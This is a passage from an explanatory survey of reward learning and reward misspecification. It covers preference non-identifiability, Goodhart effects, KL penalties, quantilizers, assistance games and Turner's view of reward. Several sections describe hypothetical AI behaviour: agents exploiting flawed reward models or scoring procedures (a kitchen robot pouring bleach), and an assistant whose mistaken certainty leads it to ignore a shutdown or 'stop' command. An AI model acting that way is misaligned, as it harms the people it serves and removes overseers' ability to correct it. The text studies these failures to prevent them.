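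The list could go on indefinitely, because the planner in the third row ignores the reward function and so fits the habit equally well with any other reward function. By the same reasoning, every reward function is compatible with every policy (Theorem 1), so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

An assistant in this position risks a large loss whatever it chooses. If it must pick one of two options for the person, each worth between −1 and 1, either pick could be worse than the other by as much as 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other policy has a smaller worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem of this kind, by Tom Everitt and colleagues, that whatever the agent does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

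Watching the person in more environments does not help when the planner is unknown, because each new observation can be explained by the planner instead of the rewards. It helped with the patient at several hospitals only because the learner already knew the patient's planner.

### Why the simplest explanation is no better

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Their argument then has three steps:

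1. Applying a planner to its reward function gives the policy. A program for any compatible pair therefore becomes a program for the policy with a short addition, of length a: $K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + a$.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build a degenerate pair from it with another short addition, of length b. For the third row, the addition amounts to "follow this policy whatever the rewards are, and set all rewards to zero". So $K(\text{degenerate}) \le K(\pi) + b$.
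3. Together these give $K(\text{degenerate}) \le K(p,R) + a + b$ for every compatible pair, including the simplest one.

The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest explanations. Reversing the sign of a reward function and having the planner reverse it back also leaves the policy unchanged and takes very little extra code. So simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a sensible account of what someone wants from its exact opposite.

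None of this shows that the sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this as a conjecture. A sensible account has to specify how far each action falls short of what the person wants, which the policy does not reveal. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account would have to specify how much of each price was due to this bias, and explain why the bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements about such biases vary between cultures, and sometimes with the order of the questions, so a simple rule probably can't extract them from behaviour.

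Even a small difference in complexity would matter. If a learner halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of program, 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. More data would never correct this, because both explanations make the same predictions.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest description, but they would need to know the sensible pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered counting running time, but this does not exclude the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the standard degenerate pairs, but a learner could then combine two of those pairs, using one in some situations and the other in the rest.

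*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why this problem is worse for preferences than for physics. Suppose invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Engineers could use the angel theory without loss, since its predictions are identical. But two reward functions that predict the same behaviour can lead to very different results when an AI system maximises them.

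### Why perfect prediction leaves mistakes undefined

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, had made a similar argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). In the "easy" problem, the learner has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano thought that even with these, finding any reasonable approximation to what the person wants was a wide open problem.

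Even a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a system to imitate them, so making the model more accurate, as is usual, is not enough for the system to do better than the person. The system also needs a model of which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls this model of errors "the main affair".

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, but the same behaviour fits a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. A learner that attributed the behaviour to a bias toward short-term rewards might instead conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. It could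 then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He doubts the approach would work for designing a city or running a company. The experiments with simulated spacecraft fit this view, since everyone involved knew the pilots were trying to land.

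### What further assumptions can add

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers only inference from behaviour and simplicity, so further assumptions can get around it. They call an assumption *normative* if it favours one planner–reward pair over another that produces the same policy. People must already use such assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person went wrong. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* points out that a simple normative assumption can single out a highly complex reward function.

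The simplest assumption is that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Shah and colleagues tested it on simulated people in small grid worlds, including some who were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation. A neural network learned how these people planned while the system inferred their rewards. When the network started out imitating an optimal planner, acting on the inferred rewards earned 86 percent of the maximum on average. Without that start, the figure was less than 3 percent. Both versions also relied on the assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks. That assumption isn't enough on its own, because it also holds for a person who always plans to get the least reward.

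So one modest assumption rules out the exact opposite of a person's values, the most alarming possibility in the theorem. It does much less to separate the first coffee drinker from the fourth, and if anything favours the first. The assumption also can't be checked from behaviour, because whether someone is good at getting what they want depends on what they want. In the experiment, the researchers knew the simulated people's rewards because they had chosen them.

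A more direct approach is to ask the person what they want. If the coffee drinker says they would rather give up coffee, and the learner assumes this is true, the first row no longer fits. But speech is also behaviour that the learner has to interpret, since people can lie or misjudge themselves. *Normative assumptions answers emotions and narratives* considers training a system to discount unreliable statements, using a database of known lies and half-truths. Someone has to label that database, so the method still relies on asking people, now about which statements are unreliable. Researchers can check whether someone's statements are consistent with one another and with what they do, but consistent statements can still be wrong.

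Regret seems harder to dismiss, because people often express it when they have acted against their own wishes. *Normative assumptions regret* considers someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone by chance, and who says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the phone. If we assume that expressions of regret are accurate, this person prefers the sword. They might still be anti-rational, wanting the sword and wanting to lie about it but failing completely at lying. If they also repeatedly try to get the sword, the simplest explanation consistent with the assumption is that they are rational. Simplicity becomes useful again once the assumption has ruled out enough alternatives.

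The assumption fails when someone is being polite to the relative who gave them the phone. It also fails when a person regrets every choice, because their regret doesn't show which choices were mistakes. A learner would need a detailed account of when regret is sincere. It could ask people which regrets were genuine, but it would then have to trust their answers.

Shared human psychology could supply some of the missing detail. Almost everyone agrees that a random number should not affect what a buyer will pay. It is less clear whether a seller's insults should, and if the exchange is also being broadcast, refusing to pay much seems perfectly rational. The buyer's behaviour could change in the same way each time, but people judge the change by whether they think its cause matters. *Normative assumptions answers emotions and narratives* therefore proposes teaching a system to recognise important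 human emotions and the stories people tell about themselves before it interprets their answers.

Other researchers build the psychology into the planner. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model people who plan a little, act, and then plan again, so that a system can infer a goal even from a failed attempt. Psychologists can test such a model by giving volunteers a goal, such as winning money, but they have to assume that the volunteers want to win. A commenter on the post about emotions points out that someone who keeps losing money through inconsistent choices may enjoy making them.

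*Supervised Reward Inference* uses known goals on a larger scale, training a neural network to predict rewards directly from behaviour on tasks for which researchers know both. The method needs no theory of human error. In one test, a simulated robot arm was supposed to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but the demonstrations only showed it reaching towards the destination. Policies trained on the learned reward still covered 82 percent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 percent for the true reward, while three imitation methods made no progress. In simpler tasks, the method could also learn from arms that always reached for the wrong place, as long as the wrong place determined the right one and the network had seen enough examples with known rewards.

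However, the answers came from the simulator. Nobody has such answers for a person's choice of career or morning coffee, so the labels would have to come from human judgement, and learning from estimated rewards remains an open problem. The guarantee also requires people to behave the same way during training and use.

The most extensive source of such judgements is probably the text used to train language models. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains that if people who have tried heroin act as though they want more, a learner could infer that everyone wants heroin and that avoiding it is a mistake. A pretrained model may well be able to explain why this is absurd. But text is also behaviour, so using it this way assumes that people mostly write sincerely and sensibly about what is good for them. Developers can test whether the model's judgements match those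 of people they trust, which should expose many bad errors but can't expose errors that those people share. *Supervised Reward Inference* suggests using pretrained models to reduce the amount of data needed, but leaves this to future work.

The theorem covers only behaviour, so it does not apply to evidence from inside the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Bob can beat Alice's hand only if he has four tens. Alice bets, perhaps because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and believe from his confidence that he has the tens. The two explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions, but a copy of her decision procedure would show which is right. With a human brain, researchers would first have to establish which activity represents winning and which represents Bob,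 and that requires further assumptions.

### Whether there is a true reward to discover

The definitions of robustness and regret assume that each person has a true reward function, R\*, whether or not anyone can find it. *Normative assumptions regret* rejects this. Since no observation can establish a normative assumption, the post treats these assumptions as part of the definition of a person's reward function, not as a way of converging on it. A commenter objects that this assumes there are no independent facts about values. Someone who believes in such facts could treat the assumptions as attempts to describe them. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's argument that nobody can derive an ought from an is, and both sides can accept that behaviour alone does not show what a person's reward function is.

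Christiano suspected that progress in cognitive science was more likely to show the question was badly defined than to answer it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* similarly emphasises that people construct their preferences. If the coffee drinker's wish to quit depends on the time of day and on who is asking, there may be no fact about what the drinker really wants.

How far the true reward is a fact, rather than something we construct, therefore seems to depend on the question. Any defensible set of assumptions implies that the patient would rather be cured than die, so a learner that concludes otherwise is wrong. For the morning coffee, equally defensible assumptions give opposite answers, and someone has to choose between them.

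This changes what a proof of convergence can establish. *Supervised Reward Inference* proves that, with enough data, the learned reward approaches the average of the true rewards that go with the observed behaviour. Suppose half of the people labelling the data give morning coffee a reward of 1 and the other half give it −1. The method will then converge on 0, a reward that none of them gave. The theorem is still correct, but the labels define the "true" rewards it refers to.

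Two learners with different normative assumptions may converge on different reward functions, and more data will not remove the difference, though the STARC distance can measure it. A guarantee could require the loss to be small under every reward function that some defensible set of assumptions supports, as with people who have gaps in their rankings. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a comparable approach to predicting AI systems, whose behaviour leaves their models of the world partly unknown. It considers which actions are possible given all the models that fit the behaviour.

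The assistant should not serve the coffee drinker coffee in the evening under either the first or the fourth explanation. In the morning, no choice is good under both. A commenter on Christiano's post suggests that in such cases a system should protect the person's ability to decide for themselves, even if they end up less satisfied. That rule is sensible for coffee, but it is a normative assumption, and a system that always followed it would let people make many of the mistakes it was supposed to help them avoid.

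## Optimising a reward function that is only approximately right

A reward model can predict human judgements almost perfectly on held-out examples and still lead to bad behaviour, because an agent that maximises it moves into situations unlike those examples. The agent may behave in ways so rare in the data that a large error in their predicted reward hardly affected the model's average error.

Suppose the kitchen robot makes a single choice between scrubbing, resting and pouring bleach over everything, food included. The true rewards are 1, 0 and −10. In the training data, 50 percent of clips show scrubbing, 49.9 percent resting and 0.1 percent bleach. The reward model gets scrubbing and resting exactly right but gives bleach a reward of 2, because the surfaces looked clean. Its average error on the data is 0.001 × 12, or 0.012. A robot that maximises the learned reward uses bleach every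 time, so its true reward is 11 lower than if it had scrubbed, the largest loss possible.

Fluri and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an *error-regret mismatch*. Their positive result is that a low enough average error does guarantee low regret if the data cover every action in every state. For a single choice, the reasoning is short. The robot picks a worse action only if the model overrates that action or underrates the best one, and these two errors together must be at least as large as the regret. If every action makes up at least a share p of the data and the average error is ε, then

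$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{p}$$

In the kitchen, this limit is 0.012 / 0.001 = 12, which gives no protection. To guarantee a regret below 1, the average error would have to be below 0.001.

The negative result is that for any fixed average error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow the mismatch. If bleach appeared half as often in the clips, the average error would halve and the robot would behave just as badly. More balanced data helps only up to a point. If there were 1,000 ways to ruin the kitchen, at least one would make up no more than 0.1 percent of any dataset, however carefully someone chose the clips. A language model has far more than 1,000 ways to write a harmful answer.

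### What a penalty for departing from normal behaviour changes

Developers usually train language models with a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, the model's behaviour before this stage of training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy π₀, multiplied by a weight λ. For a single choice, the best policy under the learned reward R̂ and this penalty is

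$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,\exp\!\big(\hat R(a)/\lambda\big)$$

so each action keeps some of its original rarity. If the reference policy acts as in the training clips, weakening the penalty has these effects:

| Penalty weight λ | Scrubs | Uses bleach | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 50% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
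| 0.2 | 77% | 23% | 1.22 | −1.51 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 98% | 1.98 | −9.76 |

The learned reward rises with each row of the table, but the true reward rises at first and then collapses. A moderate penalty therefore makes the flawed model useful. Someone who could see only the learned reward could not tell where to stop.

Fluri and colleagues show that mismatches remain possible with such penalties. Suppose the model gives bleach a reward of 10 instead of 2. The average error rises only to 0.02, but at λ = 1 the robot uses bleach 92 percent of the time. An action with probability p under the reference policy becomes common once its learned reward is somewhat above λ ln(1/p). As p shrinks, this threshold rises so slowly that the action's contribution to the average error still tends to zero. For any fixed λ, a rare enough action can therefore ruin the policy without noticeably affecting the test error.

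### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

The pattern in the table is an instance of Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". One cause is too little data, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes another that operates even when the error in the learned reward is small everywhere.

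Their account starts from a policy's *occupancy measure*, the list of discounted frequencies used in the earlier proofs that returns are linear. The policy's expected return is the dot product of this list and the reward function (each frequency times its reward, added up). The occupancy measures that policies can produce form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. Optimisation moves the policy's occupancy measure through this polytope in the direction that most increases the learned reward.

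With one state and three actions, the solid is a triangle. Suppose the robot can scrub quickly, scrub carefully or rest. The learned reward, or proxy, gives these 5, 4 and 0, while the true reward gives 4, 5 and 0. The robot starts by choosing at random:

| Point on the path | Quick | Careful | Rest | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3 | 3 |
| Edge of the triangle | 5/9 | 4/9 | 0 | 4.56 | 4.44 |
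| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

At first, the robot rests less and scrubs more, which increases the return under both reward functions. It then reaches the edge of the triangle, where it no longer rests at all. No changes that would increase both returns remain, and the robot can increase the proxy only by replacing careful scrubbing with quick scrubbing, which lowers the true return.

In larger problems the path meets many faces and has to turn at each one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that on the path of steepest ascent, the proxy gained per unit of distance never increases from one stretch to the next. The path therefore points further and further away from the direction the proxy would take if nothing were in the way, and the risk of a fall in the true reward grows. The risk is smaller when the angle between the two reward functions is small. (They measure this angle after removing differences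 that cannot affect the policy order, as the STARC distance does.)

In 19.3 percent of 30,400 experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the proxy was optimised. The experiments used grid worlds, random environments and tree-shaped ones, with proxies that blended the true reward with a second random one. The effect is therefore common in small problems, but the figure does not predict how often it occurs elsewhere, because it counts falls of any size and a random blend is a crude model of how learned rewards go wrong.

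### Stopping before the fall

The geometry also gives a stopping rule. Suppose the angle between the proxy R₁ and the true reward is at most θ. Write η for a policy's occupancy measure and MR₁ for the part of the proxy that affects comparisons between policies. Training should stop at the first policy πᵢ for which the next step satisfies

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1\rVert$$

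The left side is the increase in proxy return per unit of distance. The rule is to stop as soon as the path turns more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's direction. Until then, every reward function within θ of the proxy is at most 90° from the direction of travel, so the return under any of them cannot fall.

In the triangle, the two reward functions are about 22 degrees apart, which makes the right side 1.39. The first stretch gains 3.74 per unit of distance and the second only 0.71, so the rule stops the robot at the edge, where the true return is highest. The rule protects against every reward function in the permitted range, although only one is true, so it can stop too early. If the proxy had been exactly right and the developer still allowed for an error of 22 degrees, stopping at the edge would have given up the rise from 4.56 to 5.

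In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment's size and type. Karwowski and colleagues found this loss surprisingly high and recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

The harder problem is finding θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the learning algorithm and the amount of data, or from expensive expert judgements of the true reward. If the estimate is too low, the worst case can be as bad as with no stopping rule. A low test error does not show that θ is small, since the two reward functions in the bleach example are 145 degrees apart despite an average error of 0.012. A learner that infers the reward from demonstrations using a slightly wrong discount factor has no guarantee of an angle below 60 degrees, and a developer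 who allowed for 60 degrees would have to stop at the first turn of more than 30 degrees.

### Omitted features and extreme errors

The loss in the triangle was small because the proxy included everything that mattered. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that leave something out. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The robot's proxy depends on only some of these attributes.

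Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The value of a state is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts at 1, 5, 5 and 7, for a total of 18. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As it optimises the proxy, the system may pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, for a total of 20, but it ends at about 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

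Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation of a proxy that omits some attributes of value settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for one the proxy includes. Their main theorem is that the loss is unbounded for every incomplete proxy if and only if, for every level of value, the achievable states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. When this condition holds, some state in each such set has the highest proxy score, but the robot can beat that score by sacrificing slightly more of an omitted attribute, which takes it out of the set. If the omitted attribute can fall far enough, complete optimisation therefore ends below any given level of value.

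The theorem assumes that the robot optimises completely and that the omitted attributes have no reasonably high lower bound. A recommendation system that users can leave may never come close to meeting either condition. Reward learning is likely to omit attributes, though, because judges cannot reward what they don't see. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents trained to care about all the attributes that people care about, and finds conditions under which a proxy can still lead to catastrophe.

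A different condition concerns how often very large errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the learned reward as the sum of the true value V and an error X, and ask whether a KL penalty keeps the error under control. The answer depends on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, which means that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

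$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad\text{for all } t > 0$$

Suppose a policy raises its expected learned reward by 10 solely through error in the learned reward. It can do this by producing outputs with an error of 1,000 in 1 percent of cases, or outputs with an error of a million in 1 case in 100,000. If the reference policy's outputs exceed an error of x with probability 1/x², which is a heavy tail, the first option has a KL divergence of about 0.08 and the second about 0.00015. The divergence keeps shrinking as the exploits become rarer and more extreme, so the KL penalty cannot prevent them. If the probability is instead e⁻ˣ, both options have a divergence of about 10, and the penalty works.

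Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error in the learned reward is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high learned reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy and being no more useful than it. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper bound, then the true value grows without limit as the penalty for diverging from the reference policy weakens. They do not claim that training would always find the useless policies, and they note that a bounded reward function rules out this failure.

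Kwa and colleagues also examined two open-source reward models. In samples of 16,000 to 30,000 texts, the rewards mostly looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for inputs with extreme scores found none worth exploiting. This is mildly reassuring, but the models were small, and the experiment measured rewards rather than errors. The assumption that errors are independent of the true reward is harder to defend, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. In the bleach example the rewards are bounded, so no tail is heavy, yet the robot still ruins the kitchen because the reward model is most wrong where the true reward is lowest.

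### Measurements on language models

The standard measurements began with Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in 2022. Measuring overoptimisation with people would take enormous numbers of judgements, so they let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human judges and trained other reward models on its answers. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, the gold reward gained by picking the best of several answers followed the curve

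$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more data made the fall gentler.

Later work found the same pattern outside the original set-up. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports overoptimisation in ordinary RLHF, in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and in systems that only select among finished answers. Overoptimisation can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

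Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers and p is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning treats training as a choice among independent draws from a bell curve. The best of n draws exceeds the average by roughly σ√(2 log n). M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and a divergence of K allows about as much selection as picking the best of eᴷ. Whichever limit is lower decides the gain, so a developer should let the permitted divergence grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

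Aouad and colleagues had a gold model with 70 billion parameters compare answers to up to 1,000 prompts, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest model, a curve based on the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gain achieved, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0 percent, and it did slightly better than the square root for the smallest model when the comparisons were noisy. The exact form is therefore less certain than the general finding that returns diminish very quickly. Under the square-root rule, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the best gain by only about 40 percent.

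The theory is better at explaining why the gain levels off than why it falls. Aouad and colleagues show that their limit is attainable using a case in which the learned reward equals the expected true reward given the data. In that case, further optimisation neither helps nor harms. A fall therefore requires a reward model that rates some answers more highly than its data justify. The gold model in all these experiments is itself a learned reward, so the curves show how far one model departs from another. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

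### Methods that hold back on purpose

If the learned reward will always be somewhat wrong, a system can be made safer by optimising it less. The main proposals guarantee different things:

| Method | Guarantee | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | no step lowers the true reward | the angle between learned and true reward is below a known limit |
| Quantilizer | no expected harm exceeds 1/q times its level under the reference policy | the reference policy does little harm on average |
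| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | a lower limit on the change in true reward | learned and true reward have a known correlation under the reference policy |
| Worst case over several rewards | the lowest candidate return is as high as possible | the true reward is among the candidates, on a comparable scale |
| Assistance game | by the assistant's own estimate, asking a free question never makes things worse | the assistant's beliefs include the truth and it interprets the person correctly |

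Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilizers* in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by learned reward and then picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so expected harm can grow by at most that factor, however wrong the learned reward is. With q = 0.1, the robot in the bleach example uses bleach 1 percent of the time and otherwise scrubs, for a true reward of 0.89, which is higher than that of any policy in the earlier table. With q = 0.01, it uses bleach 10 percent of the time and the true reward falls to −0.1.

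This is the least demanding guarantee in the table, since it assumes nothing about the learned reward. However, the system can do only what the reference policy already does sometimes. To find a brilliant new strategy that the reference policy would find once in a trillion attempts, the system needs a q of about one in a trillion, which also permits harms to become a trillion times more likely. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the system is meant to go beyond what people can demonstrate, which is what makes reward optimisation attractive.

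A penalty can use information about the learned reward's quality. *Correlated Proxies* assumes that learned and true reward have a correlation r above zero across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Writing σ for the spread of each reward there, it proves that

$$\frac{J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\hat R}(\pi)-J_{\hat R}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\hat R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

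Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. It grows very quickly when a policy does things that the reference policy almost never does. In the bleach example, r is 0.78. For the policy with λ = 0.5, the theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 0.20 over the reference policy, and the real improvement is 0.25. For the policy with λ = 0.2, the guarantee disappears because χ² rises from 0.7 to 52. The KL divergence rises only from 0.3 to 1.5, so it is a much weaker sign of the problem.

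The correlation is as hard to obtain as the angle. About 37 percent of random samples of 1,000 clips would contain no bleach. The correlation in those samples would be 1, so the formula would set the penalty to zero.

Penalising differences in occupancy measures, rather than in individual actions, matters most in long tasks. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy eventually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in individual actions did not improve on the reference policy, even with the best penalty weight. The reference policy scored −72.6 and unrestricted optimisation scored −599. The chi-squared penalty on occupancy reached −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. These results use the penalty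 weight that gave the best true reward, which a developer could not observe, although the method also worked across a fairly wide range of weights. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, but they differ for agents that take many steps.

Another approach is to keep several candidate reward functions and choose the policy whose worst result is best. If two candidates give quick scrubbing, careful scrubbing and resting rewards of (5, 4, 0) and (4, 5, 0), tossing a coin between the two ways of scrubbing gives an average of 4.5 under both, while either way alone could give only 4. However, the choice depends on how the candidates are scaled. Doubling the second function leaves its ranking of policies unchanged, but the policy with the best worst result is then to always scrub quickly. Karwowski and colleagues avoid this by giving all candidates the same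 length, and show how to find the best worst-case policy over all reward functions within an angle θ of the proxy.

In practice, developers approximate the candidates by training several reward models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes such ensembles as a practical way to reduce overoptimisation. They help where the models disagree, but models trained on similar data may all overrate the same rare behaviour. If every model gives bleach a high score, taking the worst case doesn't help, because the lowest score is still high.

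### Assistants that stay uncertain and ask

The methods above fix in advance how cautiously to optimise. In an *assistance game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the assistant instead tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows. It assigns a probability to each candidate reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the person or asks questions.

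Suppose the robot knows that scrubbing is worth 1 and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that bleach is worth 2 and a 10 percent chance that it is worth −10. Without asking, it should scrub, because bleach is worth only 0.8 on average. If it asks first and the owner answers correctly, it can expect 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. The question is therefore worth 0.9. In general, for any two options with values U₁ and U₂,

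$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(U_1, U_2)\big] \ge \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U_1],\, \mathbb{E}[U_2]\big)$$

so learning which option is better before choosing cannot lower the expected result. When one of the options is being switched off, the same inequality gives the assistant a reason to let the person switch it off.

The robot's reason to ask disappears along with its uncertainty. If it becomes 99.9 percent sure that bleach is worth 2, asking gains only 0.011, and it will go ahead without asking whenever the downside of a question is larger than that. This is sensible if its probabilities are right, but they may be wrong, an objection Eliezer Yudkowsky called the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose every reward function the robot considers depends only on how clean the surfaces look. All of them favour bleach, so no answer could change its decision. If the owner shouts at it to stop, the robot's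 best explanation is that the owner has made a mistake. Ryan Carey showed in 2017 that errors in an assistant's reward model can remove its incentive to follow a shutdown command.

The theorems on misspecification make this worry more concrete. An assistant that assumes a slightly wrong discount factor can fit all of a person's behaviour with a badly wrong reward function. More data of the same kind would only make it more confident, so it would stop asking questions when it most needed correction.

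The natural reply is to give the assistant a wider range of hypotheses, including some in which its model of people is wrong. This helps, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result limits how wide the range can be. If the assistant considers every possible combination of values and errors, a shout of "stop" fits both an owner who hates bleach and an anti-rational owner who loves it, so asking would again be worthless. A useful assistant needs assumptions strong enough that it can learn from answers but weak enough that they don't rule out the truth, and no theorem yet shows how to find them.

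Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a different form of interaction, in which the person replaces the proxy at regular intervals according to how the world has changed. For example, if diversity has fallen too far, the next proxy rewards diversity. They show that in their model this can benefit the person even under adversarial assumptions about how the robot optimises, so the benefit does not depend on the robot's estimate of its own uncertainty. The person must still notice what has been lost in time to restore it, and the robot must accept the new proxy.

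## Whether a correct reward function would produce an aligned system

The methods for cautious optimisation assume that a system will pursue whatever reward function its developers choose. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes this. If he is right, Skalse's programme would be aimed at the wrong problem, because developers could train on exactly the right reward function and still get a system with other goals. They might also get a good system from a reward function that describes nobody's values.

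### Reward as a cause of habits

Turner's first argument, from 2022, is known by the slogan "reward is not the optimization target". It concerns policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models. These methods compare the reward for the network's actions with the expected reward, then adjust the network so that actions that did better than expected become more likely in similar situations. The reward sets the direction and size of each adjustment, but the calculation doesn't require the network to represent reward or have it as a goal.

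Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press adjusts the robot's network while it is processing information about rubbish, grippers and bins, so the adjustments strengthen its habits of dealing with them. Later the robot works out that the button causes these adjustments. It could press the button itself, but that would gradually turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor. If it has come to care about tidying, it has a reason not to press the button.

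Two familiar arguments that reinforcement learning produces agents that seek reward both face objections. The first relies on theorems that reinforcement learning converges on the policy with the highest return. Those theorems generally assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and Turner replies that a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. The second is that training selects for high reward and must therefore select for agents that seek it. But training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object there, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

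Turner calls a system a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. In 2022 he reasoned that an agent would have no concept of reward early in training, so training could not strengthen a desire for it. Language models, however, are trained on text about reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins, and he is now less confident that training will not produce a reward optimiser. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce one unless someone sets out to make one.

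### Whether the outer–inner split asks for too much

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Turner extends the argument to a whole strategy for alignment. The strategy is to find an objective that is safe for a very capable agent to maximise, then train the agent to care only about that objective. Turner thinks that finding the objective is harder than alignment itself, that making the agent care only about it may be too, and that alignment requires neither.

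Turner's example is an AI system meant to make diamonds. The developers write a procedure that scores each plan by how many diamonds it seems likely to produce. An agent perfectly aligned with this procedure pursues high scores, and pursues diamonds only as a means to them. If some plan would exploit a flaw in the procedure, the agent has a reason to look for it, so the developers must defend the procedure against an adversary they built. Turner is 95 percent confident that any such objective can be exploited. He adds that nobody knows how to write a safe one even for copying a strawberry and then doing nothing else. Since people have failed as thoroughly with simple goals as with complicated ones, he blames the method and not the complexity of human values.

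He proposes treating the *loss function*, the number that training reduces, as a chisel, which need not look like the statue it carves. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs first gives it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treats help teach the dog to stand, even though the trainer does not value lifted paws for their own sake.
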